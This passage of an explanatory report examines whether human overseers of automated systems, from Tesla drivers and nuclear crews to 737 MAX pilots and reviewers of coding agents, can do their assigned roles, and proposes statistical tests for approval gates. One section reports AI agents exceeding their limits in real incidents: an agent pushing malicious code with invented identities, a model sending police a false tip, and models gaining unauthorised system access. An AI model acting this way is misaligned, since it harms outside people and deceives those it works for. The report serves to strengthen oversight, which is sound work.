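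The table also shows how much of that time was left for noticing and responding. The calculation assumes a stationary hazard, a speed of 108 kilometres an hour and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. Under these assumptions, braking takes up about 2.1 seconds of the visible time.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left to notice and respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | at least 7.9 s |
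| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 2.9 to 7.9 s |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | up to 2.9 s |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | none |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so inattention was a large part of the problem, rather than too little time for an alert driver to react. Five seconds is still not long. If drivers responded as slowly as those in the takeover experiments, about a third would react too late with 2.9 seconds left, but fewer than one in a hundred would with 7.9 seconds left. Drivers who were already watching the road should be faster. The other 50 crashes were probably a mixture, including some in which even a good driver could only have reduced the force of the impact.

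In 82% of 135 incidents with usable records, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the same was true of steering. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, so the car's check on its human overseers did not establish that they were ready to act.

NHTSA interprets the late responses as inattention, but records of braking and steering do not show where a driver was looking. Some drivers may have seen the hazard and expected the car to respond, in which case reminders to watch the road would not have helped them.

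The detailed analysis also found 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off automatic steering without realising it. Turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled it, but cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. The driver had to notice both that the car was drifting and that they now had to steer it. NHTSA found that other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed assistance, which may make this mistake less likely.

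Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023. It accepted that, in some circumstances, the system's controls might not be enough for a product that needs constant human supervision. The regulator closed its investigation in April 2024.

### Warnings in poor visibility

A later investigation concerns whether drivers get a warning early enough to act on it. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a more capable Tesla system that also requires driver supervision. It relies on cameras, which glare, dust and other conditions can impair. Tesla added software meant to detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the decision on 18 March 2026 to upgrade an earlier inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars.

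The regulator had identified nine crashes, one fatal, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the collision. The system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

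Unlike the Autopilot analysis, the opening document does not state how long each hazard was visible to the driver, so nobody can tell whether an attentive driver could have avoided these crashes without help. Tesla can argue that a supervising driver must look out for glare and slow down regardless of any alert, but a driver who sees that the sun is low may still not know that a camera has lost the car ahead. If the driver's role depends on knowing this, the alert must come early enough to act on.

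An engineering analysis can end with or without a recall, so upgrading the inquiry to one was not a finding that the system is defective. The evidence available in March was too limited to show how much warning drivers had received.

The document also shows how slowly Tesla responded to the fatal crash, which happened on 28 November 2023. The driver had seconds at most to respond after an alert. Tesla reported the crash under federal crash-reporting rules on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. Other drivers could encounter the same weakness during those seven months.

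### How long agents' actions went unnoticed

An AI agent can act on a distant server or website while nobody is watching, so investigators also need to know how long a person took to notice. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to find protected data on a simulated network. It deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. They occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

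The agent's unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert may have come as much as three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

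In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A maintainer outside AISI, whose role was to decide what code the project accepted, recognised the problem and refused. The conditions for checking were favourable. The code could not enter the project until somebody accepted it, so taking longer to check did no harm. The maintainer could also inspect the code itself, whereas Grigorev had relied on his agent's description.

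One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code. AISI describes the margin between success and failure as narrow in several cases, because people's vigilance prevented harm that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

No human was in place to stop an Anthropic model from sending the police a false tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model claimed to recall somebody matching the description, although the page contained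 no description of the killer. Anthropic had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later. Until then, the police had not known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. No human overseer had noticed the false lead before the spam filter stopped it. Police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Bot Mutiny reports.

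The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That description is reasonable for the tip because nobody read it, but the delay would have been just as long if an officer had acted on it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each, an outside partner had built an exercise that was supposed to be isolated but was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models had done. The search missed some transcripts, and in August 2026 staff collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, found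 the fourth case, which dated from January.

| Incident | Action | First noticed by the organisation running the test | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's cybersecurity exercise | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | up to about 3 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | about 7 months |

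These delays are not representative of AI agents in general, because all three incidents occurred in tests and were investigated because something had gone wrong. But they show that keeping a record is different from having an overseer. Someone who reads a log weeks later can tell the people affected and perhaps help repair the damage. Preventing the false tip would have required someone to act before the model submitted the form, and nobody had the job of approving the form.

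People could not realistically read every record instead. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first search selected. A person who spent one minute on each of those and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 76 years to read them. Claude found no other case of similar or greater severity, but that result depends on how well one AI model can judge the records of others.

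### An overdose that passed several checks

In medicine, one of the most detailed accounts comes from a book, *The Digital Doctor* (2015), rather than an official accident investigation. In it, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 2013 overdose at his own hospital. A doctor meant to prescribe one 160-milligram tablet of an antibiotic to a 16-year-old boy. The ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and produced an order for 38½ tablets.

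The software displayed an overdose warning, but the doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed it. A robot then packaged the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but when she scanned the bar codes, the computer confirmed that they matched the order. The boy took them all and had a seizure, but survived.

The first sign appeared with the order, and the warning followed at once. Staff could have prevented the overdose at any point before the boy took the tablets, so they all had more than the few seconds a driver has. But Wachter reports that pharmacists were seeing alerts on nearly half of all medication orders, so this one did not stand out. The bar-code check also falsely reassured the nurse, because it could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, not that the order was right.

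The case is imperfect evidence about clinicians who check software, because a person made the original mistake and Wachter's account is not an independent official inquiry. Still, it shows that adding people to a process does not necessarily add independent checks, since each person may accept something that looks wrong because it has already been approved.

### Responsibility after a failure

Unlike courts, the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Its finding that the Tempe operator failed to monitor the road therefore explains part of the crash but does not establish who is responsible for it.

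The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish proposed the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the people in the car, whereas the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the criticism fell on the operators or pilots.

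The criminal case over the Tempe crash seems at first to fit this pattern. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody at Uber faced criminal charges for turning off the Volvo's emergency braking or for putting one person in the car instead of two.

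Yet the operator deserved some of the blame. She had accepted a paid job whose main duty was to watch the road, completed three weeks of training and learned that Uber prohibited phone use. She chose to watch a television programme, which put other people at risk. Elish's argument is much stronger when a person tries to do the job and cannot, as when an alarm leaves too little time to respond or the display hides the relevant fact.

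But a person who accepts a duty may still be unable to perform it. Even if the operator had left her phone in her bag, her mind might still have wandered during the 74th trip around the same route. Uber could also foresee that some operators would look at their phones, because it had already caught 18 doing so. It is reasonable to blame both the operator for what she chose to do and Uber for relying on a safeguard that it had reason to doubt.

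In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. In a civil case in August 2025, a federal jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused its request to overturn the verdict.

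The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held responsible for a crash even when the driver accepts responsibility. It allows for several parties to share responsibility, which suits these systems better than looking for the one person who could have intervened. The jury was deciding a single case on its facts, so the verdict does not establish that drivers in general cannot supervise Autopilot.

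### The successes that investigations miss

Investigations usually begin after harm has occurred, so investigators' files contain many failed interventions and few successful ones. Suppose drivers encounter 1,000 hazards that their cars do not handle. If the drivers avoid 990 collisions, investigators will have 10 crashes to study, and if they avoid 500, investigators will have 500. In either case, every file describes a driver who failed to prevent a crash, and investigators cannot calculate the drivers' success rate without knowing how many hazards there were.

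This limits what the Autopilot analysis can establish. Drivers who braked in good time probably avoided a crash and never entered the sample, so late braking in 82% of incidents does not mean that 82% of drivers respond late. Similarly, the times for which hazards were visible show that many of these crashes were avoidable, but not what share of drivers would have avoided them.

Even the count of failures is incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. In its poor-visibility investigation, NHTSA warned that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Comparing manufacturers by reported crashes could therefore penalise a company for collecting better data.

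Companies can record successful interventions. When an Uber operator took control, the tablet displayed two buttons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for unusual but harmless behaviour by the car. Uber could have compared the hazardous takeovers with the crashes, but it would also have needed to count the times when an operator missed a danger and nothing happened. Those misses may go unrecorded, for example when a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the operator never takes control.

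## How to test an assigned human role before relying on it

Testers know how many hazards they presented, so a test can supply the success rate that investigation files lack. Nuclear power, aviation, car manufacturing and medical devices have established ways to test whether people can do what a design relies on them to do. These methods differ in how they handle time, whom they test and what counts as a pass.

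### Timing a nuclear crew

Nuclear power stations that were operating in the United States before 1979 must keep at least one set of the equipment that shuts down the reactor free of fire damage. Where two sets share a fire area, they are usually protected by a wall that withstands three hours of fire, or by detectors and automatic extinguishing combined with either a one-hour wall or a gap of more than 20 feet. Some plants asked to rely instead on people who would go out during a fire and set valves and switches by hand. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007, is the agency's guidance to its staff on judging such requests.

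An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. If a crew succeeds once in three attempts, the action is feasible but not necessarily reliable.

The plant first defines the action and the fires that would make it necessary. It then calculates the time available, from the cue for the action to the moment damage would prevent a safe shutdown. Because fires differ, the plant can assume the worst, for example that the fire destroys everything in the room at once and the detectors respond late. It can also model particular fires and allow for uncertainty.

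Next, one randomly selected crew demonstrates the action with the smallest staff the plant ever has on duty. The clock starts at the first sign of fire and stops when the crew has confirmed that the action worked. The measured time includes finding the right procedure, calling the fire brigade, briefing the operator, collecting tools and walking to the valve. People can easily forget these steps when they estimate how long it takes to turn a handwheel.

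The plant then allows extra time for whatever the demonstration left out, such as smoke, a locked door, hoses across the corridor or a slower crew. In 2004, a panel of experts working for NRC concluded that the time available should be about twice the demonstrated time. NRC later abandoned the rule it wanted this figure for, and it does not require plants to use the figure. Suppose the damage occurs 40 minutes after the cue. A crew that takes 16 minutes in the demonstration passes even when the plant doubles its time to 32 minutes. A crew that takes 22 minutes succeeds in the demonstration but fails with the doubled time of 44 minutes.

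Doubling the time makes late finishes much less likely, but it leaves less margin than it may seem. If crews' completion times have a log standard deviation of 0.28, as in the earlier control-room example, and a plant has exactly twice the time that one randomly chosen crew needed, about 4% of other crews would still finish late, partly because the first crew may have been unusually fast. With no extra time, half would finish late. This calculation includes only differences between crews, so any delay from smoke or locked doors would use up some of the same margin.

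The plant must also check access, staffing and cues. It should generally not count on an action in a place exposed to the fire, or one for which smoke could seriously reduce visibility. The operator cannot also belong to the fire brigade for the same fire. When a valve closes by itself, the only sign may be a change in which indicator light is on, with no alarm. NRC warns that operators are more likely to miss such a change. The plant can compensate by posting somebody at the valve or by telling operators to check it often. One faulty signal can also make several displays agree and look normal, so operators need a separate source of information. Grigorev had no such source when his agent's plan matched the wrong record.

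If the crew fails the demonstration, the plant can store tools beside the valve or assign more people, then test again. Alternatively, it can install fire protection or argue that its estimate of the time available was too pessimistic. That may be true, but the argument allows a plant to change a calculation and keep an action that its crew could not complete. The rule is otherwise strict. Plants should not rely on any action until a crew has demonstrated it, and they have to repeat demonstrations of complex actions periodically. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, runs to 98 pages and includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle.

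The NRC acknowledges that the method may not work at all for complex actions when tens of minutes or less are available, because too much then depends on the particular fire and crew. Drivers have only seconds, so one demonstration and a rule of thumb for the margin would not be enough for them, although the method's division of the problem still applies.

Two other nuclear documents cover the wider design. The NRC's human factors review model, NUREG-0711, has twelve elements, from studying operating experience to monitoring people's performance once the plant is in use. One element deals with important human actions, and another requires tests of the finished design. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to calculate, validate and track time limits. An earlier edition gave criteria for deciding whether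 designers could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it. Under that edition, a safety analysis could count on the operator only after a minimum time, which the plant's design had to provide.

### The assumptions behind the 737 MAX

Boeing also tested people before relying on them, but its tests of the 737 MAX left out much of what made the pilots' task hard. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of the aircraft's two angle sensors measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds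 later.

Boeing had to classify how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately act to relieve the extra force on the control column and would follow the procedures they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed such assumptions. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Because a lower grade carried less strict requirements, these assumptions about pilots reduced what Boeing had to prove about MCAS.

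In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the column getting heavier. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this in flight. A false reading from that sensor also made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

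Three crews met this combination. The first, on a Lion Air flight, countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A different crew flew the same aircraft next, on 29 October 2018. They countered the movement more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the electric trim's cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the nose was still trimmed downwards, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest, the electric trim was on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

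The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. In the nuclear regulator's terms, the role was feasible but not reliable. The role would have passed a test that included only the first crew. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once.

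In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to limit the harm if pilots did not respond as assumed. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found the existing methods of assessing human error unsatisfactory.

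Practice has partly changed since then. The FAA's 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, standardises how manufacturers analyse failures in large aircraft. Its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, still lets them count the crew's response as reducing a failure's severity, but not "in lieu of appropriate system design". They have to consider whether the crew can detect the failure and act in time, and what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. This last question is the most useful addition because the answer shows how much of the safety depends on the pilots.

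Manufacturers have worked on how to run the tests. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and identified twelve topics, including pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots. In December 2024 it published a method for predicting crew errors, according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), published a year later, distinguishes manufacturers' and regulators' test pilots from crews who represent the aircraft's users. The FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilots' reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* in Aviation Week. The FAA's 2024 guidance does not specify what share of pilots must respond correctly.

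### Drivers and users of medical devices

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for cars' electrical and electronic systems, carmakers rate each malfunction by how badly it could hurt people, how often drivers are in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved can avoid harm. The last rating is called controllability.

| Class | Meaning | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
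| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Controllable in general | practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | less than 90% |

The class affects how carefully the manufacturer must engineer the system. If a malfunction could kill people in an everyday driving situation, a class C3 rating means the system has to meet level D, the strictest of four safety levels. Class C2 lowers this to level C, and class C1 to level B. As with MCAS, the manufacturer has less engineering to do when it expects more of people.

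ISO 26262 describes a test that can support a C2 rating. The test comes from a European code of practice for driver assistance systems. Twenty people experience the malfunction, and all 20 must meet criteria the manufacturer set in advance, such as staying in their lane. According to the standard, a similar test for C1 may not be feasible because it would need too many people. C1 ratings are therefore likely to depend on expert judgment or on experience with earlier cars.

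By these thresholds, the supervising drivers' role in the Volvo track experiment would be in class C3, since only 72% of them avoided the object in the road. ISO 26262 would not have applied, because the car was working as designed and could not detect such objects. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind.

Medical-device companies test for a different purpose, which is to check whether people can use a device without making mistakes that could cause serious harm. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. The company identifies the critical tasks, where such mistakes could happen, and has participants perform them in a realistic setting with the final version of the device. Participants get only the training that real users would get, with some time to forget it, and nobody helps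 them during the test. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask participants what happened.

The FDA sets no pass mark. The company has to find the cause of each serious mistake, then either change the design to reduce the risk or show that further changes would not reduce it. This suits a test of 15 people, which can reveal many problems but cannot measure how common they are. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but one that affects one in a hundred has only a 14% chance.

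FDA has no such recommendations for clinical decision support software, but developers could easily adapt the method it recommends for devices. The critical task would be to notice when the software's recommendation is wrong, and participants would work at the pace of a real ward.

### What a perfect score proves

A test with no failures shows less than most people expect. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent participants all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The lowest rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

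Lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If a test has 20 successes in 20 trials, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 86%, which is below the 90% that defines class C2. A manufacturer would need 29 successes in a row to show 90%. If all 15 people in one group of medical-device users succeed, the test shows a rate of at least 82%. One success by a single crew shows only 5%, which is why a nuclear plant needs the extra time as well as the demonstration. The table gives the number of trials needed to show a given success rate at 95% confidence.

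| Success rate to show | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 trials without a failure. Few of the experiments on drivers, doctors or users of agents had that many participants. In the studies where people looked for planted errors, none came close to a perfect score.

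Small tests can also reject roles that people perform fairly well. If 95% of drivers can handle a malfunction, the chance that 20 out of 20 will do so is only 36%. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit in the 299-trial test, the role will still fail that test 78% of the time. A manufacturer that repeats the test with new drivers until it gets a perfect score will eventually get one by luck, so it has to record the number of attempts. It also has to decide before the test how many failures it will allow.

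These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that both the participants and the cases resemble those in real use. Sixty trials with six people give much less information than 60 trials with 60 people. A larger sample does not correct an unrealistic test. Boeing's simulator exercise did not include the alarms, so running it with 299 pilots would not have shown how they would respond when the alarms sounded.

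### Checklists and experiments for AI oversight

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to show that people can oversee those systems effectively, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check this. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly choose which decisions to override.

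The checklist is cheap, and small companies can use it without hiring psychologists. But a role can pass it while the overseer still misses most of the errors. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan would have met an item on training, yet flawed advice lowered their scores. The list also has no natural end, since an auditor could keep adding items, such as skills and shift lengths.

Experiments measure the result directly, but they are expensive and the findings may not transfer from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues also point out that some errors have no agreed definition. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no decision can satisfy all at once, so researchers cannot simply count the unfair decisions an overseer caught. A company can still test whether overseers catch clear errors, such as the system rejecting a job applicant because it misread their qualifications.

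They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to base the choice on how much harm a missed error could do. A checklist may be enough for a system whose mistakes are easy to reverse. If the provider's risk assessment counts on a person to prevent serious harm, somebody should measure how often people succeed.

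Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework that helps specify what to measure. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, so a test has to measure how quickly and how well the person takes control. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs among good ones, so a test must include both. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either does alone, so a test has to compare their joint performance with that of each working separately.

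The framework also separates the people who use an AI system from those who oversee its use, and it distinguishes several levels of oversight. A radiologist may correct a single report, a developer may notice over months that the software is becoming less accurate, and a compliance officer may order the developer to retrain it. These people see different information and have different amounts of time, so each role needs its own test. If a hospital has tested only its radiologists, it does not know whether anybody would notice the software gradually becoming less accurate.

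Official standards could determine what kind of evidence companies need. In 2025, Langer and colleagues reported that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a Trustworthiness Framework. ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight, was then a committee draft, an early version that experts were still negotiating. The European work matters more for the AI Act because a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If that standard contained only a checklist, few companies would have a legal reason to pay for an experiment. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 and later, which gives the standards bodies time to include performance tests.

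### Planted cases in daily work

A test before launch measures only how well overseers perform at that time. Airports keep testing their screeners on the job with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to raise the alarm, the software displays a message identifying the threat as artificial and showing whether the screener detected it. If the screener did, they check the bag again without the inserted picture. The airport learns how many threats its staff detect during normal shifts, and the screeners see threats they might otherwise never encounter in their careers.

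The same method could work for people who check AI. A hospital could occasionally insert a wrong draft among the replies its doctors review, and block it from reaching a patient if a doctor approves it. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among those that paid testers reviewed, whereas an employer would be testing people who have their own work at stake and have formed habits over months of reviewing.

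The main difficulty is making the planted cases realistic. If an inserted knife looks crisper than the rest of the image, screeners can learn to spot the editing instead of the knife. A planted command that mentions a database the user has never heard of would be just as obvious. The command has to fit the user's current task, so someone, probably with the help of another AI model, has to write it for that situation. The software must also block the planted command if the user approves it, because otherwise the test would cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

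Planted cases also make errors more common. The experiments on visual search found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so reviewers who meet a planted error every week may become more alert to real ones. The measured rate applies as long as the planting continues and reviewers cannot tell planted cases from real ones. If the employer stops after a month, attention may decline again, and the measured rate will then be too optimistic.

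Measuring one person's detection rate takes a long time. If someone answers 100 requests a day and one of them is planted, an observed detection rate of 90% still has a margin of error of about six percentage points after 100 working days. A team of 50 could measure its overall rate with the same precision in two days, so planted cases are better for monitoring a role than for ranking employees. Ranking would also give people a reason to refuse anything that looks like a test. Staff should know that planted cases exist, but not when they will come, and should learn the result of each one immediately so that nobody wastes time investigating an invented attack.

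### Testing a coding agent's approval gate

These methods can be combined into one procedure for an approval gate, where a coding agent stops to ask a person for permission to run a command. The procedure draws on practices from several fields and is not an existing standard, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company has 200 engineers who each answer ten requests a day, 250 days a year, which comes to 500,000 requests a year.

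The company starts with the hard cases by listing the actions it could not undo, such as deleting a live database, publishing a password or sending customer records outside the company. For each action, it writes a request that looks routine because the important fact is outside the request. Examples include a "terraform destroy" command that follows a swapped record and a harmless-sounding file that contains full invoices. Incident reports and refused requests supply more cases. Every dangerous case also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a command that deletes real duplicates, because otherwise an engineer could pass by refusing everything.

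The company then checks how much time the overseer has. A gate that waits for an answer should leave as much time as the person wants, but the company has to confirm that its gate does wait. It should run the hard cases in an isolated copy of its systems, under the settings its engineers actually use. If a standing rule lets a dangerous command through without a prompt, the overseer had no time to respond, and the case counts as a miss. Where engineers only watch and interrupt, they have from the first visible sign of the command until the first irreversible deletion, which may be a few seconds.

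Next, someone writes down what an overseer would need to know to judge each hard case, then checks whether the request includes it. An engineer judging a "destroy" command, for example, needs to know which resources it would delete, whether anyone is using them and whether a backup would survive. If the request includes none of this, the role has failed the test and the company doesn't need to run an experiment. This check would have revealed the weakness in Grigorev's arrangement in a few minutes.

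The workload in the test should match a busy day. Participants do their own work and answer their usual number of requests. The hard case comes after a long run of harmless ones, because Anthropic's paid testers refused less often late in a session. The company should choose participants at random from everyone who uses the agent, including new employees and people who work late, but excluding those who built the gate. Participants should know that the company sometimes runs tests, but not that one is planned for that day.

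The pass rate should depend on how much harm the company is prepared to accept. Suppose it estimates that one request in 5,000 is seriously harmful, or 100 a year, and it can tolerate five of them getting through. The engineers must then catch at least 95%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company could give one hard case each to 59 engineers and accept no misses, or to 93 and accept one. It should also limit how many of the harmless counterparts people can refuse, for example to 10%.

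If there are a dozen kinds of hard case, 59 trials include only about five of each. Five successes in five trials show only that the success rate is at least 55%, so people could often miss one kind of command even when the overall result is good. A command that could destroy the company should be tested in 59 trials of its own.

Most current approval gates would probably fail this test. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best display refused 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, the chance of refusing 59 unsafe requests in a row is about one in ten million, and 24 of the company's 100 harmful requests would get through each year. A failed test would still be useful, because the company's risk assessment could then use the measured rate instead of an assumed one.

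A passing result is valid only while the conditions stay the same. The company should repeat the test when it adopts a new model, when the agent gets access to a new system, or when somebody changes the default permissions or the wording of requests. It should also repeat the test if the number of requests rises sharply or if someone approves a harmful command in real use. Even a better model needs a new test, because it may make fewer mistakes but describe them more convincingly.

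Between tests, the company can plant one hard case a month for each engineer. If the engineers still catch 95%, it should expect about ten misses in 200 cases. It could retest them after any month with 17 or more misses, which would happen in only about 2% of months if the catch rate were still 95%. If the rate had fallen to 90%, this rule would trigger a retest in about four months out of five. Answering the planted cases would take the whole company less than two hours a month if each took half a minute or so, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but writing realistic cases would take far longer.

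### Failures that nobody has foreseen

One objection is that such tests cover only failures somebody has anticipated, while human overseers are needed largely to handle unexpected ones. This objection fits Reason's paradox about leftover tasks, and it is statistically correct. A 95% success rate applies only to cases like those in the test, however many trials are run, and not to kinds of failure the test left out.

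However, many of the failures in the record were of a known kind. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Uber trained its operators to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and programmers have long known that a command that deletes servers can delete the wrong ones. In each case, somebody could have tested the overseer's response under realistic conditions before the accident.

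Tests can also include surprises. The NRC expects training to prepare operators for departures from the expected sequence of events. A company could ask outsiders to invent hard cases and keep them secret from the gate's designers and users. The results would show whether people notice a problem that does not match any example they have seen. They would not give a failure rate for truly new events, but they would be better evidence than results from cases everyone had practised.

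A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. If engineers approve a quarter of the dangerous commands the company knows about, the company has no good reason to expect them to do better with commands it hasn't thought of. If they pass, the company still has to follow the FAA's advice to aircraft makers and work out what happens when the person does nothing.

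## What to change when the role cannot be done

If overseers fail a test, the system's designers can give them more time, reduce the time they need, send them fewer cases or make safety depend less on them. Asking people to try harder does none of these things. On the Volvo test track, 16 of the 60 drivers who had both training and reminders still hit the object in the road.

### When the driver does not respond

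Inagaki (2018), in *何のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what?"), presents a critique of Level 3 as defined in the 2016 version of J3016. Inagaki wrote the critique with Sheridan, the engineer behind the scale of automation described earlier. As they read the standard, a Level 3 system signals the driver to take over and switches itself off some seconds later, even if the driver has done nothing, in which case nobody is controlling the car. They ranked this design against three alternatives.

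| Message to the driver | If the driver does nothing | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Take over. The system will switch off once you are driving." | The system keeps control and brings the car to a low-risk state | 1 |
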